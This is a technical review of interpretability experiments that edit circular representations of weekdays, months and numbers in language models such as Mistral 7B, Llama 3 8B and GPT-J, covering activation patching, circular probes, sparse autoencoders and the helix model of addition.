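# Rotation and phase-shift interventions on periodic representations of dates and numbers in language models

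## Periodic representations and how an edit tests them

Several language models encode a weekday, a month or a number partly as an angle, or position on a circle. In a phase-shift intervention, the experimenter changes that angle while the model is processing a question and checks whether the answer changes to the one the new angle implies. If it does, the circle plays some part in producing the answer; otherwise, the circle may be only a pattern that appears when researchers plot the data. Most of the work uses open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-J), because anyone can download them and read and overwrite their intermediate results.

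### From text to answer scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe each layer as adding two outputs to the old vector, one from an attention step and one from a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called the hidden state, or the residual stream at that point.

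At the last token of the prompt, the model turns the final hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top answer.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the question "Two days from Monday is" after a short opening phrase. To answer correctly, attention has to carry the day from the input token, "Monday", to the last token, "is", and later computation has to give "Wednesday" the highest logit. An edit to the hidden state on "Monday" therefore has little effect if it comes after the layers in which attention copies the day.

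### Why a week fits a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put them on a line, and Sunday ends up six steps from Monday, although it is the day before. A circle removes the problem. Let $T$ be the period, the number of steps after which the cycle repeats, and place value $n$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

The angle $2\pi n/T$ is the phase. For weekdays, $T = 7$, so each day adds 51.4 degrees. Monday is at (1, 0), and Thursday, three days later, is at 3 × 360/7 = 154.3 degrees, or (−0.90, 0.43). Moving forward two days adds 102.9 degrees from any starting day, and moving forward one day from Sunday returns to Monday without a special rule for wrapping around.

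Ordinary numbers don't repeat, so one circle can't distinguish them all. A circle of period 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same point, so it encodes only the last digit, and a circle of period 2 encodes only whether a number is even. Several circles together narrow the value down. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit numbers with a helix, their name for circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus a straight line. A Fourier number feature is a pair of directions in the hidden state that encodes the cosine and sine for one period.

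Training produces these circles. Researchers usually find them by fitting a circular probe, a linear map that sends each hidden state to the point on a unit circle that matches its day, month or number. A good fit shows that a linear map can extract this information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, has circles for days and months too, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of their 49 weekday questions correctly.

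### Replacing the value instead of deleting it

The standard tool for checking use is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out step by step. In the weekday case:

1. Run the model on "Two days from Thursday is" and save the hidden state on "Thursday" at some layer.
2. Run it on "Two days from Monday is", and at the same layer overwrite the hidden state on "Monday" with the saved one.
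3. Let the later layers run as usual and read the logits. The answer should move from Wednesday towards Saturday.

This swaps the entire vector, so it is a full-layer patch. It locates the day at that token and layer but doesn't show which part of the vector carries it. A circle edit changes only the two coordinates on the fitted circle, from Monday's point to Thursday's. The experimenter can compute the new point from the label "Thursday" without running the second prompt. The prediction is the same as for the full-layer patch. The point moves by 154.3 degrees, or three days, so the model's answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

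Researchers also test the circle by deleting it, usually with mean ablation, which replaces part of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. But deletion predicts only that answers get worse. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablating a component does harm if the component matters for anything in the prompt, such as the language, the topic or the type of answer, whereas a well-chosen swap changes one fact and keeps the others fixed. They add that swapped-in values tend to keep the model closer to its usual internal states. The Thursday edit also has to produce one particular wrong answer out of six. With seven starting days, six replacements and seven offsets, the same rule gives 294 such predictions, and random damage would produce few of the predicted answers.

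Deleting the circle tests whether the model can do without it, while inserting Thursday's point tests whether the circle is enough to steer the answer. The two tests can give different results because a model may represent the day in more than one place. If the two circle coordinates encode Thursday while the rest of the vector still carries traces of Monday, the later layers receive conflicting inputs. Engels and colleagues dealt with this by mean-ablating everything outside the circle at the edited token. This isolates the circle but makes the hidden state less like any the model would produce by itself.

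### Setting, turning and steering

People describe three quite different operations as "rotating" a representation.

Setting a phase puts the point at a chosen target wherever it was before. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit directions that span the circle's plane, and the current coordinates are $(x, y)$, then the edited hidden state for target angle $\theta'$ is

$$h' = h + (\cos\theta' - x)\,u + (\sin\theta' - y)\,v.$$

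Turning by a fixed angle $\delta$ multiplies the current coordinates by a rotation matrix:

$$(x, y) \to (x\cos\delta - y\sin\delta,\ \ x\sin\delta + y\cos\delta).$$

Setting a point to the target day's position and rotating it by the angle between the two days give the same result on a perfect circle, but real points scatter. Suppose Monday in some prompt sits at 10 degrees with radius 0.8, rather than at the ideal 0 degrees with radius 1. Setting it to Thursday puts it at exactly 154.3 degrees with radius 1 and erases whatever was specific to that prompt. Rotating it by 154.3 degrees puts it at 164.3 degrees and keeps the radius at 0.8. Rotation also works without knowing the day in the question, since the same matrix takes Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday. The prediction is that every answer moves forward by three days.

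Steering changes the direction of the whole hidden state. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split a hidden state into its length $r$ and its direction, and compare methods that tilt the direction towards a concept such as positive sentiment. One method replaces the state with $r(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$, where $s$ is the concept direction, $\gamma$ is the chosen cosine of the angle to it, and $v$ here is the part of the original direction at right angles to $s$. This angle measures how strongly the state lines up with the concept. Unlike an angle on a circle of weekdays, it has no period and its values don't correspond to days. Tilting the full vector also rescales everything else the vector holds, which a circle edit by itself does not.

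Most published experiments on days, months and numbers set a target phase directly, without applying a rotation matrix. Engels and colleagues insert the target day's point. Kantamneni and Tegmark insert the fitted vector of the target number. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, set the angle for each period $T$ to $2\pi n'/T$, where $n'$ is the sum they want the model to use, and scale up the radius they find in the original run. The conference slides of Engels and colleagues describe "changing the model's hidden state along the circle", which sounds like a rotation, but the formula in their paper replaces one point with another. When these edits succeed, they show that the model responds to the point's position, but not that the model itself gets from Monday to Wednesday by rotation.

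### What counts as success

Researchers report three kinds of number, and they are not interchangeable.

A logit difference is a gap or change in the raw scores. In the running example, the natural choice is the logit of Saturday minus the logit of Wednesday, just as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) subtracts the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most because it detects partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged and because most patching effects add up in logits. However, each study defines its own version. Engels and colleagues subtract the target answer's logit from the original answer's, so their best edits have negative values. Kantamneni and Tegmark subtract an answer's logit before the patch from the same answer's logit after it. We therefore can't tell which edit was stronger by comparing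 a 7 in one paper with a −2 in the other.

The hit rate is the share of edits after which the model's top answer is exactly the predicted one. Feucht and colleagues call it interchange intervention accuracy when the new value comes from another prompt. In their example, they patch the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and count a hit if the model outputs December.

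The third measure compares a partial edit with the full-layer patch at the same token and layer:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after the edit} - \text{score with no edit}}{\text{score after the full-layer patch} - \text{score with no edit}}.$$

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, normalises its patching results by a fraction of the same form. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition experiments, patching the full layer raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 and patching in their fitted helix raised it by 7.21, each at its best layer, so the helix achieved about 86% of the full effect. This share can exceed 100%, since the full hidden state may also contain components that lower the correct answer's logit.

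The measures can disagree badly. The logits below are invented, for "Two days from Monday is" with Thursday as the target.

| | Wednesday | Friday | Saturday | Saturday minus Wednesday | Share recovered | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12 | 9 | 4 | −8 | – | Wednesday |
| Full-layer patch | 4 | 9 | 12 | +8 | 100% | Saturday |
| Edit A | 3 | 10 | 9 | +6 | 88% | Friday |
| Edit B | 5 | 5.2 | 5 | 0 | 50% | Friday |
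| Edit C | 9 | 8 | 10 | +1 | 56% | Saturday |

Edit A shifts the logit difference by 14 points but misses, because Friday's logit rises above those of both answers being compared. Edit C shifts it by only 9 points and hits. If an edit behaved like A on nine prompts out of ten and like C on the tenth, its average shift would be 13.5 points and its hit rate 10%. Edit B is the case that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. It mostly suppresses the old answer and flattens the scores, yet measured by logit difference it has half the effect of a full patch. Looking at each answer's logit separately reveals this.

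A hit rate records only whether the target answer becomes the model's top choice, so it misses a large shift that leaves the target in second place but counts a tiny shift that breaks a near tie. Hit rates also depend on how accurate the model is without edits. Mistral 7B gets 31 of the 49 weekday questions right, so even a flawless substitution of Thursday for Monday will sometimes produce the model's own mistake about Thursday. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoid this by patching only on problems that the model already solves.

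### Where the idea came from

Researchers first found these circles in networks trained only to do modular arithmetic. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on addition modulo 53, where sums wrap round after 52 as hours do after 12. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later it began to solve new ones, and as it reached perfect accuracy, the vectors for the 53 numbers formed a circle when plotted along their two main directions.

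Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does with its circles. Theirs had one layer and learned addition modulo 113. It maps each input $a$ to $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, and combines two inputs through the school identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

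and its partner for the sine. That amounts to adding the two angles. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which peaks at the correct sum.

A single circle barely separates the correct answer from its neighbors. With $w = 2\pi/113$, an adjacent answer would score 0.998 of the maximum. The network therefore uses five frequencies, whose waves all peak together only at the correct answer. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

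Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock, after the way one works out on a clock face that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. They also found networks that use a different method, the Pizza, which averages the two input points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. In a smaller example with seven numbers, 0 sits at 0 degrees and 2 at 102.9 degrees, so their midpoint lies at 51.4 degrees, half the angle of the correct sum. For 3 + 2, the midpoint lies at 128.6 degrees, half of the 257.1 degrees for 5. All midpoints in a given direction or its opposite belong to the same sum.

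The Pizza works poorly when two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average falls near the centre, where all the slices meet. Its output scores therefore include a factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which depends on the distance between the inputs and is absent from the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart in networks trained on addition modulo 59. In a network with attention fixed to a constant, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the output scores for each of three circles, against about 75% for the Clock formula. A similar network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock.

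*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that both procedures are versions of a single, more abstract one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) takes the rotation account of addition as settled and extends it to multiplication.

The Pizza result is a reason for caution in interpreting the experiments on large models. Both methods start from the same circles, and both change the answer from 2 to 5 (Wednesday to Saturday) when one input moves from 0 to 3 and the other stays at 2. A lookup table with one entry for each pair of inputs would do the same, as would a model that converted the day into an ordinary number, added, and converted back, which is close to what Feucht and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B. A successful circle edit on "Monday" is therefore good evidence that later layers use the day's position on the circle, but it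 doesn't show which of these procedures they carry out.

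## Moving a weekday or month to another point on its circle

Engels and colleagues say they were the first to show that a language model actually uses a circular representation of a concept. Working with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the representation of the day or month in a question to another point on its circle and measured how much the answer changed to match.

### The questions and the models' mistakes

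The weekday prompt reads "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the month prompt reads "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 weekday questions. Twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months give 144 month questions. Engels and colleagues took each model's answer to be the day or month with the highest logit, so a model gets the Monday example right if "Wednesday" has a higher logit than the other six days, even if an unrelated word has a higher logit than "Wednesday".

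| | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 / 49 (59%) | 143 / 144 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 / 49 (63%) | 125 / 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 / 49 (16%) | 10 / 144 (7%) |
| Expected from guessing | 7 / 49 (14%) | 12 / 144 (8%) |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing on either task, although it has both circles. The two larger models also fail when the same sums are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". Their success with the calendar therefore doesn't come from a general ability to take remainders.

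*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, lists every question that either of the larger models got wrong. Mistral answers 26 of 28 weekday questions correctly when the duration is four days or less, but only 5 of 21 when it is longer. It misses all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day, where the correct answer is the starting day. In 13 of its 18 weekday mistakes, Mistral's answer is one day too early, as if it had counted the starting day as day one. Of its 19 mistakes on months, 17 are one month too early.

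Llama's weekday mistakes follow another pattern, with all 20 wrong answers being Tuesday (11 times), Thursday (7) or Wednesday (2). Eleven of the 20 come from questions that start on Thursday or Friday. This looks more like a bias toward certain day names than poor counting, and Llama makes only one mistake with months. Engels and colleagues applied their edits to all 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions, including those the models got wrong, so these error patterns carry over into the results.

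### Building the edit

For example, to make the model treat Monday as Thursday in the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the intervention edits the hidden state of the input token "Monday" at one layer.

1. Collect the hidden states on the day token for all 49 prompts, and find the five perpendicular directions along which they vary most. (This is principal component analysis, or PCA.) Let $W$ be the matrix of these directions. It reduces a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers to five.
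2. Train a circular probe $P$, a matrix with two rows and five columns, to send those five numbers as close as possible to the ideal point of the starting day:

$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_{j} \left\lVert P'W h_j - \mathrm{circle}(\alpha_j) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the number of the starting day in prompt $j$, and $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha_j)$ is its point on the unit circle, with period 7 for days and 12 for months.
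3. Compute Thursday's point, $\mathrm{circle}(3) = (-0.90,\ 0.43)$.
4. Replace the hidden state with one that has Thursday's circle coordinates and is average in every other respect.
5. Run the remaining layers and read the logits.

Reducing each hidden state to five numbers guards against overfitting. A linear map from 4,096 coordinates can generally send 49 hidden states to any 49 points, so a perfect fit to a circle would not be evidence of circular structure. With five coordinates, the probe must match 98 target values with only ten adjustable numbers.

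The formula for the fourth step contains a slip in print. It subtracts the average hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, from a point on the circle, which has two. Passing the average through the probe first makes the sizes agree:

$$h^{*} = \bar h + W^{\top}P^{+}\left(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - P W \bar h\right).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over all prompts, and $\alpha'$ is the replacement day. $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which maps a point on the circle to the shortest five-number vector that $P$ sends to that point, and $W^{\top}$ turns those five numbers back into a full hidden state. Applying the probe to the result gives $PWh^{*} = \mathrm{circle}(\alpha')$ exactly. The subtracted term is small, because the seven ideal points average to the centre of the circle and a probe that fits well therefore sends the average hidden state close to the centre too.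 The edited state is roughly the average state plus a fixed displacement that represents Thursday.

This formula doesn't use the original hidden state, so at a given layer, changing Monday to Thursday writes exactly the same vector as changing Friday to Thursday. The edit therefore discards everything specific to the prompt at that token, including anything attention has already brought over from the earlier word "Two". The day token does contain some of this information, since Engels and colleagues attribute much of the straight-line structure in their plots of that token to the duration. The last token can still get the duration directly from "Two".

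### Baselines and the sign of the score

Engels and colleagues replaced the starting day in each weekday question with each of the six other days, which makes 49 × 6 = 294 edits per layer. For months they made 144 × 11 = 1,584. (Their text calls the replacements other values of β, their symbol for the duration, but their formula replaces the starting day or month.)

Their score is the original correct answer's logit minus the target's, averaged over all these edits. In the running example, this is Wednesday's logit minus Saturday's. A negative score means that the target's logit is higher than the original answer's on average.

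They compared the circle edit with no edit, the full-layer patch, mean ablation of the whole hidden state, and a PCA patch. The PCA patch copies only the five principal components from a real run on the Thursday question and leaves the rest of Monday's hidden state unchanged.

Suppose that without an edit the original answer leads the target by $D$ logits on average. A full-layer patch at the first layer turns the Monday question into the Thursday question, so the target leads by as much as a correct answer usually does. Over all pairs of days, the original answer's average lead is then exactly $-D$, which makes the scale symmetric around zero.

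Mean ablation should score about zero, halfway between no edit ($+D$) and a perfect swap ($-D$). If the model has no information about the starting day, its logits depend only on the duration, so each pair of days enters the average twice with opposite signs and cancels. In practice, later tokens may already carry some information from "Monday" from the layers before the edit, which pulls the scores for both mean ablation and a perfect swap towards $+D$. Even so, an edit that only destroys the day should score about zero, and only an edit that installs the new day can push the average well below that. If $D$ were 3, an average of −2.4 would mean that the edit had covered 90% of the distance from no edit to a perfect swap.

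### Effects by layer

In early layers, the circle edit has almost the same effect as the full-layer patch, in both models and on both tasks. The edit sets only two coordinates in an otherwise average vector, while the patch copies the whole hidden state from the other question. Engels and colleagues consider this evidence especially strong for weekdays. The patch also supplies the duration information stored on the day token, and the circle edit removes it, so the close match means that neither model depends much on that information.

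The circle edit usually beats the PCA patch as well, even though the circle lies inside the five components that the PCA patch replaces. The difference comes from how the two methods treat the rest of the hidden state. The PCA patch leaves it unchanged, including any traces of Monday, while the circle edit replaces it with an average. The PCA patch also does worse than the full-layer patch, so some information about the day that later layers can use lies outside the five components.

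This comparison changes both the number of dimensions and the treatment of everything else, so it can't show that two dimensions represent the day of the week better than five. A fairer baseline would patch the five components and also average out the rest, but Engels and colleagues don't list one. They wrote in an early version of the preprint that the circle edit "sometimes" outperforms the PCA patch, and changed this to "usually" in the conference paper.

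The effect drops off at layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token. Engels and colleagues located this step with 40 pairs of questions, 20 that differed only in the duration and 20 only in the starting day or month. For each pair, they copied the output of one attention or MLP step from one run into the other and measured the share of the logit difference this recovered. They put the new answer's logit first in this difference, the reverse of their convention for the circle edits. The MLPs on the day and duration tokens matter early on, then attention copies the result to the last token, where MLPs carry out the rest of the computation.

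Only a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, do most of the copying. Of the ten most influential heads for each task, six are shared between weekdays and months in one model and seven in the other. The printed tables show this overlap between Mistral's weekday heads and Llama's month heads, and vice versa. Two unrelated models wouldn't share so many head numbers by chance, so one pair of labels is almost certainly swapped. With that corrected, the overlap suggests that each model handles days and months with largely the same components.

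Engels and colleagues compute the 96% error bars around their averages as if all 294 weekday edits or 1,584 month edits were separate measurements, but the edits aren't fully independent. For one target day and one duration, the six edits that start from different days all write the same vector, so the runs can differ only through what later tokens read from the starting day in the layers before the edit. For edits at early layers, the weekday experiment is closer to 49 distinct computations than to 294, and the error bars are probably too narrow. The direction of the main result isn't in doubt, but small differences between methods are less certain than they appear in the plots.

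### No hit rate

Engels and colleagues report only average logit differences, not how often any of these edits produced the intended answer. They write on their conference poster that the edit "predictably changes the model's output", which fairly describes the logits but is stronger than anything they report about individual answers.

On weekdays, the models' own mistakes would have limited a hit rate to 63% for Mistral and 59% for Llama, since each combination of replacement day and duration is the target equally often. On months, the limits are 87% for Mistral and 99% for Llama, so Llama on months would have been the cleanest test.

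A simple remedy is to count an edit as successful when it produces the answer the model normally gives to the replacement question, whether or not that answer is correct. If Mistral answers "Sunday" to "seven days from Thursday", then an edit from Monday to Thursday should also produce "Sunday". Matching a mistake would be better evidence than matching a correct answer, because it would show that the edited state leads the model through the same faulty computation as the real word.

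### Points off the circle

Engels and colleagues also inserted points that don't correspond to any weekday, to find out how Mistral uses the two coordinates. At layer 5, they tried 100 angles, 3.6 degrees apart, and 21 radii from 0 to 2 (real days are near radius 1). The edit works as before, with $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$ in place of the replacement day's point. They recorded which day had the highest logit for each of the roughly 2,000 points and plotted the results as coloured maps for durations of two, three, four and five days.

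If Mistral used only one of the coordinates, or position along some other straight line through the plane, each map would divide into parallel strips. If it used the angle, each map would divide into seven wedges that meet at the centre, each about 51 degrees wide, and moving a point from radius 0.5 to radius 2 at the same angle would not change the answer. The wedges for "three days from" would be in the same places as those for "two days from", but every answer would be one day later.

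Engels and colleagues conclude from the maps that Mistral treats the circle as a two-dimensional representation with the day encoded in the angle. The basic edits can't establish this because they test only seven points, all at the same distance from the centre. The model could be responding to each point's direction or just matching seven familiar locations. Testing positions at half or twice the usual radius distinguishes these explanations, since ordinary text never produces those positions.

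The wedges would not require Mistral to compute an angle, though. Suppose later layers score each day $k$ by how far the point lies in that day's direction:

$$s_k = r\cos\left(\theta - \frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

The radius multiplies all seven scores equally, so the highest-scoring day is always the one nearest in angle. Seven ordinary linear detectors would therefore produce the same map as a mechanism that rotates the point by a continuous amount. Recording only the top answer hides the difference, because the map changes colour abruptly at the edge of a wedge even if the logits shift smoothly across it. The plots of phrases like "very early on Monday", which Engels and colleagues offer as evidence of continuity, show where the hidden states for those phrases lie, not how the model responds to them.

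At radius 0 the edited state is nearly the plain average, so the answer there reflects Mistral's default for that duration and not the day. Mistral is also weak on long durations. For five days, it gets only two of the seven starting days right without any edit, so a wedge with the "wrong" colour in that map may still match Mistral's answer for the real day. Engels and colleagues don't summarise any of the four maps with a number, such as the share of positions at which the answer matches the one for the nearest day, so readers can only judge by eye how clean the wedges are. They made the maps only for Mistral and only at layer 5.

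### A plane found without the weekday questions

The circular probe has a weakness as evidence because Engels and colleagues trained it on the same prompts they then edited, with the seven labels already placed on a circle. In a second set of edits, they instead used a plane they had found with a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of fixed vectors, using only a few of them at a time. In training, it minimises

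$$\left\lVert h - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)\right\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active vectors}),$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary vectors, $E$ determines how strongly each one contributes, and ReLU sets negative contributions to zero. The second term penalises every vector in use. (A smooth substitute stands in for the count, because training needs a quantity that changes gradually.)

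Researchers usually study the dictionary vectors one by one, which would miss a circle. Two vectors could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every day, which the penalty discourages. Learning many vectors that point to different parts of the circle incurs a smaller penalty, because one or a few are enough for each day. Those vectors point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors by similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and looked for groups whose output had an interesting shape.

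Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders on Mistral's hidden states at layers 8, 16 and 24, using a billion tokens of text, and inspected about 2,000 plots of the resulting groups of features by eye. One group at layer 8 contained the days of the week in order around a circle. The circle usually appears in a group's second and third principal components, because the first measures how strongly the group is active. This makes the whole shape more like a cone.

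People chose this plane because it showed a circle, but the weekday questions were not used to construct it. Engels and colleagues projected the hidden states of the 49 questions onto the plane and found that they formed a circle there too. They then fitted a circular probe within the plane, using the weekday labels only to set the circle's rotation and scale, and ran the same edits. The table gives the average logit difference for Mistral's weekdays, again as original minus target.

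| Probe, trained at layer 8 | Edit at layer 6 | Edit at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe on five principal components | 0.029 | −2.58 |
| Probe in the autoencoder's plane | −2.32 | −2.01 |

Intervening at layer 8 with the ordinary probe puts the target answer 2.58 logits ahead of the original one. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the target is typically about 13 times as probable as the original. With the autoencoder's plane, the lead is 2.01 logits, or a factor of about 7.5. This effect is weaker, but still far from the zero difference that comes from erasing the day. That is good evidence that the circle in general text and the circle in the weekday questions are at least largely the same.

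It is more surprising that the ordinary probe from layer 8 fails completely at layer 6. Each layer only adds to the previous vector, so neighbouring layers should hold similar representations and the probe should still work tolerably well two layers earlier. Its score of 0.029 is almost exactly what one would expect if the edit had removed Monday and put nothing recognisable in its place. The autoencoder's plane, also from layer 8, scores slightly better at layer 6 than at layer 8. An ordinary probe trained on layer 6 works slightly better still, so the layer itself isn't the problem.

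Engels and colleagues call this "intriguing evidence" that the autoencoder perhaps finds truer, or at least more robust, features than their probe does. The results could also have a simpler explanation. The ordinary probe has ten parameters and learns from only 49 nearly identical sentences, so it can fit quirks of layer 8 that help it predict the day but are irrelevant in layer 6. The probe in the plane has only four parameters, and the plane was fixed in advance using general text, so it is less able to fit such quirks even if the autoencoder has found nothing deeper. Training the ordinary probe on weekdays in varied sentences and then moving it between layers would test this explanation. The contrast comes from one task in one model, but it shows that a circular probe can support a strong edit at one layer and still point in directions that fail two layers away.

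### The circle in the answer

All these edits act on the starting day. An early version of Engels and colleagues' preprint also has a section on the answer, which the model assembles at the last token in the second half of its layers. A plain plot of the principal components at that token shows no circle of answers, because the starting day and the duration are also strongly represented there.

To remove those traces, Engels and colleagues introduced a method they call explanation via regression. They fitted the hidden states at Mistral's layer 25 as a sum of two vectors, one for the starting day and one for the duration, and subtracted the fit. This doesn't remove the answer, because across the 49 questions each answer occurs once with every starting day and once with every duration, so neither alone predicts it. The two main components of the remainder formed a clear circle, with the seven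 answers in order around it. On the last token, this circle emerged gradually between layers 17 and 29 and explained more and more of the variation. The fit for Mistral also needed a separate term for a duration of one day, which they label "tomorrow".

They then asked which components compute the answer. In Llama's month task, the answer appears at the last token at around layers 20 to 25. If attention heads were computing it or copying it from elsewhere, adding the answer to the starting month and duration should improve predictions of those heads' output. They report almost no improvement for the most influential heads before layer 25. In one layer 18 head, for example, the explained share of variation rises only from 0.95 to 0.96, whereas in a layer 28 head, where the answer is already present, it rises from 0.39 to 0.73. They conclude that the MLPs compute the answer. However, their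 tables also include a layer 19 head whose share rises from 0.40 to 0.66 on months, so the roles of the MLPs and attention heads are less clearly separated than they suggest.

Engels and colleagues inferred from the answer circle that the models "may be" using a trigonometric method such as the Clock or the Pizza in their late MLP layers. The evidence for this is weak because it consists only of a regression and a plot, and they did not test the inference with an edit that moves the answer along its circle. A lookup table could produce the same pattern. In the early text, they say they looked for a small set of MLP neurons that carry out the Clock and did not find one, and they leave open how far models use such representations for computation.

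They gave the result less prominence as the paper developed. The preprint's abstract still mentions the further circles, but their analysis has moved from the main text to an appendix. The conference abstract no longer mentions them, and the poster lists the circle in the predicted day under "Bonus Circles". The 2026 edits by Feucht and colleagues on the sum itself, which suggest that Llama 3.1 8B adds in base ten, are another reason not to interpret that circle as evidence of a Clock.

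## Patching a fitted helix into addition problems

Kantamneni and Tegmark made a similar edit with numbers. For each number from 0 to 99, they built a vector from the four circles and the line of their helix, replaced GPT-J's hidden state with it, and measured how far the model's answers to addition problems shifted accordingly. GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, solved 80.5% of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 when prompted in the form "Output ONLY a number. 37+25=". Llama 3.1 8B solves 98%, but GPT-J's simpler MLPs make single neurons easier to interpret. GPT-J also has a single token for every number up to 361, so each input number and each answer is one token.

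### Finding the periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the hidden states after GPT-J's first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, showed strong waves at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added period 100 because it was also strong and we write numbers in base ten. The helix's linear part came from the first principal component, which rises almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100. GPT-J apparently represents three-digit numbers differently, so the helix covers only numbers below 100.

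These waves are weak evidence by themselves. The period-2 wave stands out in a sample of 360 numbers and disappears in a sample of 361, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this part of their analysis preliminary. More fundamentally, a strong wave doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can recover a number's last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same text and found a stronger period-10 wave in the number vectors of an LSTM than in those of a transformer. Yet a linear classifier predicted the last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance, while with the transformer's vectors it got 85% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. A strong wave shows that the average vector for numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 7. If the individual vectors scatter widely around those averages, the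 groups overlap and a linear map can't separate them.

### The nine terms

The helix models the hidden state for a number $a$ at a given layer as

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^{\top},$$

where $B(a)$ is a list of nine functions of $a$:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right].$$

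Each column of the matrix $C$ is the direction in the hidden state that goes with one of the nine functions. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit $C$ separately at each layer:

1. Collect the hidden states on the token for the first number, $a$.
2. Reduce each one from 4,096 numbers to its first 100 principal components.
3. Use linear regression to find the 100 × 9 coefficients that best predict those components from $B(a)$.
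4. Reverse the second step to turn the coefficients into directions in the full hidden state.

GPT-J processes text from left to right, so the hidden state on the first number can't depend on the second. That leaves only 100 different hidden states to fit at each layer, and 100 components can represent them without loss. So the constraint comes from the regression, which fits 100 points with nine functions.

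In practice there are eight functions, because $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero for every whole number $a$, which reduces the period-2 circle to two points. The remaining directions are close to perpendicular, except that the period-100 sine direction overlaps with the linear direction.

### From 37 to 42

Changing 37 to 42 in "37+25=" moves the terms of the helix as follows.

| | 37 | 42 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
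| Line | 37 | 42 | 5 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | half a turn |
| Period 5 | 144° | 144° | none |
| Period 10 | 252° | 72° | half a turn |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 151.2° | 18° |

Five steps make one full turn on the period-5 circle, so the point ends where it started. On the period-10 circle the point moves to the opposite side, and on the period-100 circle it moves only 18 degrees.

The second number, 25, has angles of 180, 0, 180 and 90 degrees on the four circles. Adding these to the angles for 42 gives 180, 144, 252 and 241.2 degrees, which are the angles for 67. The angles on each circle can be added without information from the other circles, and without carrying from the units to the tens.

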